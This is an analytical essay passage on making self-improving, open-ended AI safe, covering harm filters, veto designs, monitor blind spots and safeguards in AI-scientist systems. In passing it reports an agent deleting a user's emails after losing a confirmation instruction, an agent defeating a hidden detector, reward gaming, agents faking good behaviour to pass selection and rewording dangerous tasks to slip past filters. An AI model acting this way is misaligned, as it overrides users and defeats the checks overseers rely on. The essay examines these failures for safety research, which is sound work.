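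Clune gave several reasons in 2019 for publishing the idea anyway. He thought technology does more good than harm, though he allowed that this one could be an exception. He also thought society is better off knowing about the possibility than leaving it to a few experts. And he found it hard to imagine that nobody would take this path if it is the fastest one to general AI. He called for substantially more investment, arguing that a 1 to 5 per cent chance of reaching general AI first would justify a corresponding share of resources, provided the benefits outweigh the risks, as he believed they do.

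In a later essay, which has the same structure but higher stakes, Clune writes that he has lost sleep over the question for more than a decade. He expects superintelligence to be able to cure diseases, create abundance and spare ecosystems. He also thinks humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best he can do is help make it safe. However, inevitability is a better reason to publish a warning than to found a company, because a warning helps others prepare without adding another competitor.

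Whether a careful developer reduces the danger by joining in depends on what the others would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 20 per cent chance. If only the first system to be finished matters, and the careful developer would finish first, going ahead lowers the risk as long as the rival had more than a 50 per cent chance of succeeding otherwise. But if both systems get built, and either could independently cause the catastrophe, the total risk is

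1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28

or 28 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the careful developer had stayed out. To break even, the careful developer's safety research would have to bring the rival's risk down to about 11 per cent. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses a choice of this kind with game theory and argues that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. Anyone who puts real numbers into such a calculation is therefore mostly guessing, whichever way it comes out.

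The premise that self-improving AI is inevitable is also doubtful. Humanity seems to have largely chosen not to pursue human reproductive cloning so far, although cloning has much less commercial pressure behind it than AI does. Even if self-improving AI is bound to arrive, people can influence when. Fortune reported in September 2026 that several leading figures in the industry had joined a call to slow its pace. A developer who takes that call seriously can also wait to build until safety research has caught up, an option Clune's essay doesn't discuss.

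### Safety before deployment

Sheth and colleagues start from much the same dangers but reach a stricter conclusion. They want researchers to address the risks before anyone deploys open-ended agents on a large scale, and policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable systems. Their main reason is that when one artifact passes a safety check, we learn little about the safety of the more novel ones that follow. They apply the same reasoning to alignment, since a system whose behaviour fits human values today may later change the mechanisms that keep it aligned.

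They describe one incident in which a user told the software agent OpenClaw to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software compressed the contents and lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. The user couldn't stop it remotely. This is evidence about long-running agents in general, since the agent wasn't searching for novelty or choosing tasks by interest.

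Their formula for a failed certification misses the most worrying case. It compares the harm expected from two future artifacts, and both estimates rely on what the observer knows at one moment, t. Suppose the acceptable limit is 0.01, and the observer expects a harm of 0.002 from tomorrow's artifact and 0.03 from one due in a year. Certification fails by their definition, but the observer has a year's warning and can stop the system. It would be worse if the observer expected 0.002 from both, and revised the later figure to 0.03 only after the artifact had appeared. In their notation, that is

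R_t(A_t\*) ≤ ε but R_t\*(A_t\*) > ε

This version fits the unpredictability that Sheth and colleagues describe in words. No check at time t would have caught the problem, which explains why they ask for continuous oversight as well as checks in advance.

They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an impossible triangle, in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their example is again OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. Any software that grows so fast is likely to have security holes, so the example does little to establish a law about open-endedness. Rainbow Teaming suggests the opposite, because its search for novelty improves safety testing. The triangle is more convincing as a practical limit, because reviewers with a fixed number of hours can properly check a smaller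 share of artifacts when they arrive faster or are stranger. Sheth and colleagues accept looser control for art and games than for robotics or drug discovery.

Sheth and colleagues answer three opposing views. Some researchers hope that groups of AI agents will develop cooperative behaviour and regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in controlled settings is no evidence of safety over long periods, and the case of the agents that worked together to break into Hugging Face supports their reply. They accept that open-ended search can make other models more robust, but note that the same mechanisms can produce failures outside tested conditions. Others object that safety rules would be ineffective or would delay valuable science. Sheth and colleagues answer that early analysis helps to avoid both harmful failures and hasty regulation afterwards.

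In that last answer they add that they do not want to constrain development broadly, although their opening statement calls for addressing the risks "before further development". The milder position is easier to defend, since researchers can hardly study open-ended systems without building some. It also brings them closer to Clune. Both sides want more safety research, and Sheth and colleagues suggest that the overseers could be open-ended systems too. The main disagreement is over what to do if the safety work isn't ready in time. Sheth and colleagues would hold back deployment, whereas someone convinced that the technology is inevitable has a reason to continue.

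Waiting until just before deployment to test an interest-guided system may be too late. An agent that has practised deception during training could mislead its testers, and a system that keeps learning after release has no final version to test.

### What Recursive promises

Recursive, also known as Recursive Superintelligence, is putting the proponents' view into practice. Richard Socher leads the company, and Clune and Rocktäschel are among its co-founders. In its launch announcement, quoted by The Decoder, the company says the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". It plans to begin with AI research and then move to other sciences.

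Recursive's public commitments to safety are general. Amazon, announcing a $410 million agreement for Recursive to use its cloud computers, describes the company's AI as conducting experiments on how to "safely improve itself". In the same announcement, Socher says that the company's advantage will compound as its research loops run autonomously. Clune promises that Recursive will put safety and alignment first and expand those efforts as needed when the technology becomes more powerful. His essay doesn't name an ability that would make the company pause or an outside body that would check its work.

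Some critics object to the autonomy itself. In an Associated Press article carried by Fortune, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called pursuing fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He was speaking about the industry in general, and was concerned that the process speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, took a calmer view in the same article, saying that people have used AI models to help build the next generation for years, and that attempts to have models train new ones have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

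GV, one of Recursive's main investors, says on its page *Recursive Superintelligence* that the company's system learns to identify its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. GV praises the founders' commitment to safety, as an investor would be expected to. It also mentions that four of Recursive's employees worked with Clune on the Darwin Gödel Machine. In that project, one agent's changes defeated a detector that people had written and hidden from it. A system that writes its own benchmarks would have more opportunities to raise its scores without getting better or safer.

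## Adding a test of benefit or harm to the selection signal

If a filter for human interest favours dangerous tasks, the most direct remedy is to add another criterion to it. A harm criterion removes tasks that a judge considers dangerous or gives them less weight, while a beneficence criterion gives more weight to tasks that the judge considers good for people. Researchers have proposed both, and some have tested harm criteria in related systems. OMNI-EPIC's task generator already has a one-line instruction that designs should not harm humans, but nobody appears to have measured its effect.

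### Feedback from people and from AI

Zhang and colleagues call their main proposal Open-Endedness with Human Feedback, or OEHF. It starts with a language model that has already learned from its training text what people find interesting. People then rate the model's judgements of tasks, and developers train it further on those ratings, repeating this as needed. The procedure copies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model a quality that people recognise easily but can't write down as a formula. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a backflip.

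Zhang and colleagues offer OEHF mainly as a defence against Goodhart's law, since fresh ratings can correct a model of interestingness after another system has learned to exploit it. Whether OEHF also makes the system safer depends on what the raters are asked. If they rate only how interesting a task is, the filter will match human taste more closely, including any taste for deceit. In an appendix on safety, Zhang and colleagues suggest using human or AI feedback to make the system less likely to choose dangerous tasks, which requires a separate question about harm. They add that further research is needed to show how well this would work.

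With AI feedback, a second language model rates the tasks, perhaps by comparing each one with a list of written principles. This saves human time, since a person who needs one minute per task would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to rate 10,000 tasks. But the second model learned from much the same text as the first and may overlook the same dangers. Sheth and colleagues recommend a hierarchy in which cheap monitors screen everything and pass uncertain cases to more capable or more expensive supervisors. If the monitors passed on 5 per cent of the tasks, a person could rate those 500 in a little over eight hours, but would never see a dangerous task that the monitors had failed to flag.

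Zhang and colleagues cite quality-diversity search with human feedback and with AI feedback, both from 2023, as models for such feedback. Quality-diversity search collects solutions that differ from each other and are each good of their kind, as Rainbow Teaming does with its grid of prompts. Sheth and colleagues cite the work with AI feedback as evidence that language models can generate varied, high-quality artifacts, and suggest using the same techniques to search for safety failures. That work supports the idea that a language model can steer an open-ended search by a quality nobody has defined exactly, but it doesn't show that a language model can steer by harm.

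People could also do more than rate tasks. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could choose which results the search builds on, change its incentives while it runs, stop an agent that causes trouble, and breed the finished agents further. Woolley and Stanley had earlier combined human choices with novelty search and found that human input made the search more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues propose similar studies to test whether it also makes the results safer. Because people are slow and expensive, they suggest training a model of human preferences to use instead, which is close to what OEHF later proposed.

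### Selective discovery

Adding a harm criterion is worthwhile only if a search can avoid dangerous results and still find useful ones. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed testing this with a benchmark called selective discovery. It uses MAP-Elites, a search method that divides the possible results into niches and keeps the best result found in each. The experimenter gives the algorithm two lists of niches, and the algorithm must reach a high standard in every niche on the first list without ever finding a good solution for any niche on the second.

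Suppose the niches are kinds of conversation. The first list might contain teaching, comforting and negotiating, and the second might contain fraud and blackmail. A crude algorithm could avoid working on fraud, but a good solution for fraud might still turn up as a variation on negotiating. A better algorithm would identify the niches closest to the forbidden ones and take its variations from other niches. Ecoffet and colleagues similarly suggest that an algorithm might use how niches relate in meaning to direct the search.

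Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a simpler version, in which a robot controller has to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. In ordinary training, an algorithm learns what is bad by trying it, but selective discovery requires it to predict bad results from safer ones. This strict requirement suits self-replication, where even one success could be unacceptable, better than it suits bluffing at cards. They also want to know how many more resources a search needs to reach a given level of confidence that it will stay out of the forbidden area, which the benchmark would measure.

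The benchmark is easier than the real problem in one respect, because both lists are complete from the start, whereas an open-ended system invents kinds of task that nobody has listed. An algorithm that failed the benchmark would be unfit for real use, but one that passed could still fail on a danger outside every existing niche.

### Vetoes, sums and products

A designer also has to decide how to combine harm and benefit with interest. Let I, B and H be a judge's estimates of a task's interest, benefit and harm, each between 0 and 1, and let w be the task's sampling weight before the adjustment for learning progress. Three simple designs are

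veto: w = I if H ≤ L, and 0 otherwise

weighted sum: w = I + bB − cH, or 0 if this is negative

product: w = I × B × (1 − H)

L is the most harm the designer will accept, and b and c set how much benefit and harm count relative to interest. The table shows the formulas applied to four tasks with invented scores, with L, b and c all set to 0.5.

| Task | I | B | H | Veto | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
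| Design a bridge | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Keep accurate records | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Bluff at cards | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| Trick an employee into revealing a password | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.04 |

The weighted sum gives the password trick a quarter of the training, more than record-keeping gets, because the trick's high interest offsets most of its harm. The product cuts its share to about 7 per cent, and the veto cuts it to zero however interesting it is.

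A designer can fix the sum by weighting harm more heavily. With c = 3, no task with a harm of 0.5 or above can get a positive weight, because interest and benefit together contribute at most 1.5. But the weight for bluffing then falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and a slightly duller task with the same small harm would drop out. A penalty large enough to stop the worst tasks therefore also suppresses mildly risky ones, which a veto does not affect.

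The veto gives full weight to a task with an estimated harm of 0.49 and none to a task at 0.51, although no judge can measure harm that finely. One remedy is to compare the limit with the highest plausible harm instead of the best estimate. Sheth and colleagues mention robotics methods that use confidence bounds in this way, and others that keep exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. Under this rule, a familiar task with an estimated harm of 0.3, give or take 0.1, passes, while an unfamiliar task at 0.3, give or take 0.3, fails. The rule is cautious where caution is most justified, but it most often rejects unfamiliar tasks, which are the ones an open-ended system is meant to find.

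Multiplying interest by benefit has a different fault, which is that a task with no visible benefit gets no training. Many activities that turned out to be useful would have scored near zero on benefit at first. It is probably best to reject harmful tasks first and then rank the rest by the sum of interest and benefit, so that a high benefit score can't offset a task's danger.

OMNI already multiplies each task's learning-progress weight by 1 or 0.001, so a veto could be added as one more factor. The appendix to OMNI suggests feeding opinions about harm into the model of interestingness itself. That would be riskier, because the model would output a single judgment of interest and harm together, and nobody could see how much harm was being traded for interest, as they could with a separate harm score.

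### Random mistakes and blind spots

Even a well-designed veto depends on a judge that makes mistakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 tasks, every new task was a variant of a selected one, and three rounds of selection by interest raised the dangerous share from 1 per cent to about 21 per cent. Suppose the system adds a veto that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous tasks in each round and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the ordinary ones.

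Before the veto, the dangerous tasks had a total weight of 60.04 and the ordinary tasks 1,987.92. The veto leaves 10 per cent of the dangerous weight, or 6.004, and 95 per cent of the ordinary weight, or about 1,888.5. The dangerous share after one round is therefore 0.32 per cent. The share in later rounds depends on whether the judge's mistakes are random. If they are, each surviving dangerous task again has a 90 per cent chance of rejection in the next round. If the judge instead makes the same mistakes every time, it always catches the same 90 per cent of dangerous tasks and their variants and never catches the other 10 per cent.

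| Filter | Dangerous share after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 2.9% | 8.3% | 21% |
| Veto with random misses | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| Veto with a blind spot | 0.32% | 1.0% | 3.1% |

The veto that misses at random and the veto with a blind spot both catch 90 per cent of the original dangerous tasks, so a test on the first batch couldn't tell them apart. By the third round, the dangerous share is about a hundred times larger with the blind spot than with random misses. With random misses, the odds of a dangerous task are multiplied by about 0.31 in every round. The veto with a blind spot removes most of the dangerous tasks once, and the rest then multiply at slightly more than the unfiltered rate, because the veto also removes some of their ordinary competitors. After five rounds their share would be about 24 per cent, so this veto delays the danger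 by roughly two rounds.

Raising the average catch rate would do little about this. Shrinking the blind spot from 10 to 5 per cent of dangerous tasks would gain the designer less than one further round. If the misses were random, the dangerous share would fall from round to round as long as the veto caught more than about 68 per cent of dangerous tasks each time.

Real judges lie between these extremes, and the example exaggerates the growth, since a novelty requirement would reject many variants. It still suggests using limited human review late in the run, when a short audit can reveal a large blind spot that early tests missed, provided that the reviewers don't have the same blind spot as the judge. Reviewers who read 200 randomly chosen accepted tasks after the third round would almost certainly find a dangerous one if 3 per cent of all accepted tasks were dangerous, and would have about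 a 6 per cent chance of finding one if the share were 0.03 per cent.

### Judging the task, the agent or the sequence

A filter on task descriptions acts before training, so it takes little compute and the system never learns a rejected skill. But a judge that read only the descriptions would miss problems like those in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, where even agents built on leading language models gamed rewards during use and created and reused insecure tools.

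Testing the trained agent can catch such problems. Animal breeding is somewhat encouraging, since breeders select animals by how they actually behave. Ecoffet and colleagues cite foxes, which breeders made tame in only 30 generations, and dogs, which people bred from wolves. But attempts to control an ecosystem by predicting the effect of a change have often gone wrong. Killer bees came from an effort to increase honey production, and cane toads released in Australia caused great damage without solving the problem they were brought in for. A task filter resembles these ecological predictions more than it resembles breeding, because someone has to guess what a task will eventually do to an agent.

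Unlike a fox being bred for tameness, however, a deceptive agent could fake good behaviour in order to be selected. Testing the agent also means letting the dangerous skill form first, which is not allowed under selective discovery. Developers would need to keep earlier versions so they could undo the training and, before the test, run each new version only where it could do no damage.

Judging the whole sequence of tasks accounts for combinations that are dangerous even when each task looks harmless alone. This check is the hardest to extend to an open-ended run, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of tasks. The best evidence on this check comes from AI systems that do scientific research.

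### Harm screening in AI scientists

AI scientists, such as The AI Scientist, are systems that automate research. Like open-ended learners, they move from one piece of work to the next, although a person usually sets the topic. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) criticized safety benchmarks for science because they tested only whether models refused malicious requests. Later work also covers research that could accidentally cause harm and procedures that are dangerous to carry out.

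In *SafeScientist*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added four safeguards to such a system: monitors for incoming requests, discussions among its agents, and tool use, and an ethical reviewer for the finished paper. In their main comparison, they gave it 20 high-risk biology tasks. It refused 90 per cent of them, and GPT-4o rated its safety at 4.83 out of 5 on average. Without the request monitor, the system refused none and scored 3.30.

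Nearly all of that gain comes from refusals, because each refused task automatically scored 5. If 18 refusals scored 5 and the overall average was 4.83, the two accepted tasks must have averaged about 3.3, the same as without the monitor. The monitor kept most of the dangerous work from starting but didn't make the accepted work any safer. The claim that quality didn't fall also rests on the papers from those two tasks, because Zhu and colleagues left the refused tasks out of the quality scores. Frequent refusals would be a serious fault in an assistant whose user needs an answer, but they matter less in task selection, where the system can propose another task.

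The request monitor rejects a request if either of its two filters flags it. Llama Guard is a language model that classifies risky text, and SafeChecker checks for known tricks and 17 categories of risk. On undisguised requests, Llama Guard alone rejected 79.2 per cent and SafeChecker alone rejected 84.2 per cent. If their mistakes had been independent, they would both have missed only 3.3 per cent of the requests (0.208 × 0.158). Together they rejected 86.7 per cent, so they both missed 13.3 per cent, about four times as many.

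A repeated veto fails when the filters share blind spots like this one. Some of the misses may have been deliberate, because SafeChecker can let a request through with a warning if the research is risky but worth exploring. The overlap disappeared when the researchers disguised the requests by encoding them in Base64. The filters then caught 13.3 and 46.7 per cent separately and 53.8 per cent together, and the combined figure is almost exactly what unrelated mistakes would produce. But a task generator normally describes its tasks in plain language, so the overlap on plain requests is more relevant to it. A second AI judge may therefore add much less protection than its own catch rate suggests.

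*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeScientist with a check on sequences of steps. Before the agent uses a tool, a language model checks whether the request is harmful, whether the proposed step is unsafe in itself, and whether that step and all the earlier steps are dangerous in combination. The model can then allow, modify or block the step. A separate record carries warnings from one stage of the research to the next, so a concern raised about an idea remains visible when the agent plans the experiment.

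In 80 tasks, SafeScientist had approved every individual step but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. The new check caught 63 of them, or 79 per cent. In one biology task, the agent looked up a pathogen's genome, searched for genes that resist antibiotics, and asked for a prediction of a protein's structure. The check blocked the third step and redirected the agent to a harmless organism. Across the benchmark, redirection to safer work increased by 12.2 percentage points and outright refusals by only 5.9. This is promising for an open-ended system, which could replace a dangerous task with a safer one that teaches some of the same skills.

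The check did worst on information science, where it caught 9 of 14 unsafe sequences, compared with 54 of 66 in the other fields. Swaminathan and colleagues think this may be because the check was designed to recognise the pattern of making dangerous substances, and stealing data follows a different pattern. The numbers are small, but information science is the field closest to self-replication and gaining access to computers. A filter tuned to the best-known dangers could miss others where an open-ended agent has the most freedom to act.

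The 79 per cent could also be too high. GPT-4o judged which sequences were unsafe, so the 80 leave out any unsafe ones it missed. In an informal comparison on 60 tasks, its safety scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only about 0.62 in physics and materials science. Both studies also used benchmarks made up of risky tasks, so they provide little evidence of how often the filters would reject harmless ones.

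A sequence check designed for one research project may not work over a long open-ended run. In Swaminathan and colleagues' system, the overall risk level is the highest level recorded so far, and certain combinations of warnings raise it further. If the check falsely reported a high risk in 1 per cent of tasks, a run of 500 tasks would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, after which the overall level would stay high for the rest of the run. Letting old warnings expire would solve this, but the check could then miss a system that combined skills learned months apart.

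### Gaming the filter

Goodhart's law applies to a model of harm as much as to a model of interestingness. A task generator that learns from the filter's decisions could learn to describe a fraud as "customer outreach" without changing what the agent practises. Even a generator that doesn't learn can get a dangerous task through by repeated attempts. If each wording of the task independently has a 10 per cent chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of ten wordings passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Random mistakes therefore weaken the filter when rejected tasks can be resubmitted, even though they help when a task's descendants have to pass it in every round.

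Designers can reduce this risk by storing rejected tasks and comparing new proposals with them by meaning, so that a reworded task doesn't count as new. Matching keywords can miss the same risk described in different terms, as Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge about their own method for retrieving earlier safety checks. Designers can also avoid training the generator on the filter's decisions, and keep a second filter, used only for audits, that the generator never encounters. A veto also limits what the generator gains by making a task look safer. It gains nothing further once the estimated harm is below the limit, whereas under a weighted sum every reduction in the estimate raises the task's weight.

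The filter can also weaken by itself if the agent acts as its own judge. According to *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), self-training can lead an agent to follow harmful instructions that it used to refuse. The agent may also exploit loopholes in reward signals it defined itself. A judge that shares the agent's changing weights would therefore become more permissive as the agent became more dangerous. A separate judge with fixed weights avoids this but falls behind as the tasks change, and Sheth and colleagues warn that guidance suited to an earlier stage may stop working later. OEHF's regular updates from people are a reasonable compromise because they keep the judge current without letting the agent retrain it.

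Safety reminders in the agent's prompt are probably not enough, since *Your Agent May Misevolve* found such remedies far from a complete solution.

### Abilities with good and bad uses

A test of benefit or harm could make the problem worse for abilities with both good and bad uses. Persuading a patient to take prescribed medicine might score 0.5 for interest, 0.9 for benefit and 0.1 for harm. The weighted sum used above would give it a weight of 0.9, more than any task in the table. The agent would then practise persuasion more than it would with a filter based on interest alone, and much of the skill might carry over to getting people to reveal their passwords.

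The judge could instead score the ability that a task trains, including the worst use of that ability. A strict veto would then exclude the medical task, along with most tasks in teaching, medicine and sales. No formula removes this trade-off, but a designer can often change the task to make it safer. If the reward depends on how well the patient understands the treatment rather than whether they agree to it, the agent practises explanation more than pressure. This is similar to redirecting a biology project to a harmless organism. Changing the task works only where the safer version keeps most of the value, which is more plausible for giving medical advice than for negotiating.

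### What a filter would block

False alarms could also block useful discoveries that depend on a chain of earlier tasks. If a veto wrongly rejects 5 per cent of ordinary tasks, a chain of ten has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting through. The loss is smaller if several routes lead to the same discovery. With three separate routes of ten tasks each, the chance that at least one stays open is about 94 per cent. But if the filter rejects something that all three routes share, such as any contact with strangers, it blocks them all at once. Such systematic false alarms are the counterpart of blind spots, and they do more damage than the average false-alarm rate suggests.

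A designer could set rejected tasks aside for human review instead of deleting them. If reviewers found that the filter kept rejecting a harmless subject, they could correct the filter. Sheth and colleagues propose a budget that limits how new or complex each artifact may be compared with earlier ones. This slows the search without ruling out any subject and gives overseers time to examine unfamiliar work, but it also slows harmless discoveries.

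Defensive knowledge is a harder case, because vetoing every task that involves deception would also rule out games that train models to detect lies. Designers could keep part of the benefit of these games by training a detector on recorded games, so that it never practises deceiving anyone, or by giving the tasks that require deception to a separate agent that they never release. That agent would still be dangerous, so safety would depend on containing it. With self-replication, a single escape could be irreversible, so studying self-replicating programs that people have already written seems better than training an agent to replicate itself.

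### Whose idea of benefit counts

A beneficence criterion requires someone to decide what is good for people, and raters will disagree, for instance about a task that trains a system in political campaigning. An average score would hide the disagreement, as it does with ratings of interest, and replacing a few raters could move the task up or down the list. If a company hires the raters and writes their instructions, its view of benefit could shape what a powerful system learns for years.

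As a possible solution, Ecoffet and colleagues mention that some moral rules may be objective truths that capable agents would all reach by reasoning, though they note that philosophers dispute this. Developers need a criterion long before anyone settles the question, and an agent that would eventually discover moral truths could still do harm before it does.

The system can also influence the people who judge it. Sheth and colleagues warn that language models may learn to mislead their evaluators, and that long exposure to a system's output could change people's values to match the system's. The danger is greatest for persuasion, because an agent that practises persuading people would also be learning to influence its raters. Using raters who have had no contact with the agent would help, as would comparing new ratings with those from before training.

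People probably agree more about serious harm than about benefit. Few raters would defend a task that trains an agent to steal passwords from strangers, but many would disagree about whether chess does more good than painting. This is another reason to veto harmful tasks, using a short published list of what is forbidden, and to give benefit only a small weight when choosing among the rest. A short list will leave out dangers that nobody has thought of, but lengthening it would bring back the disagreement about values.
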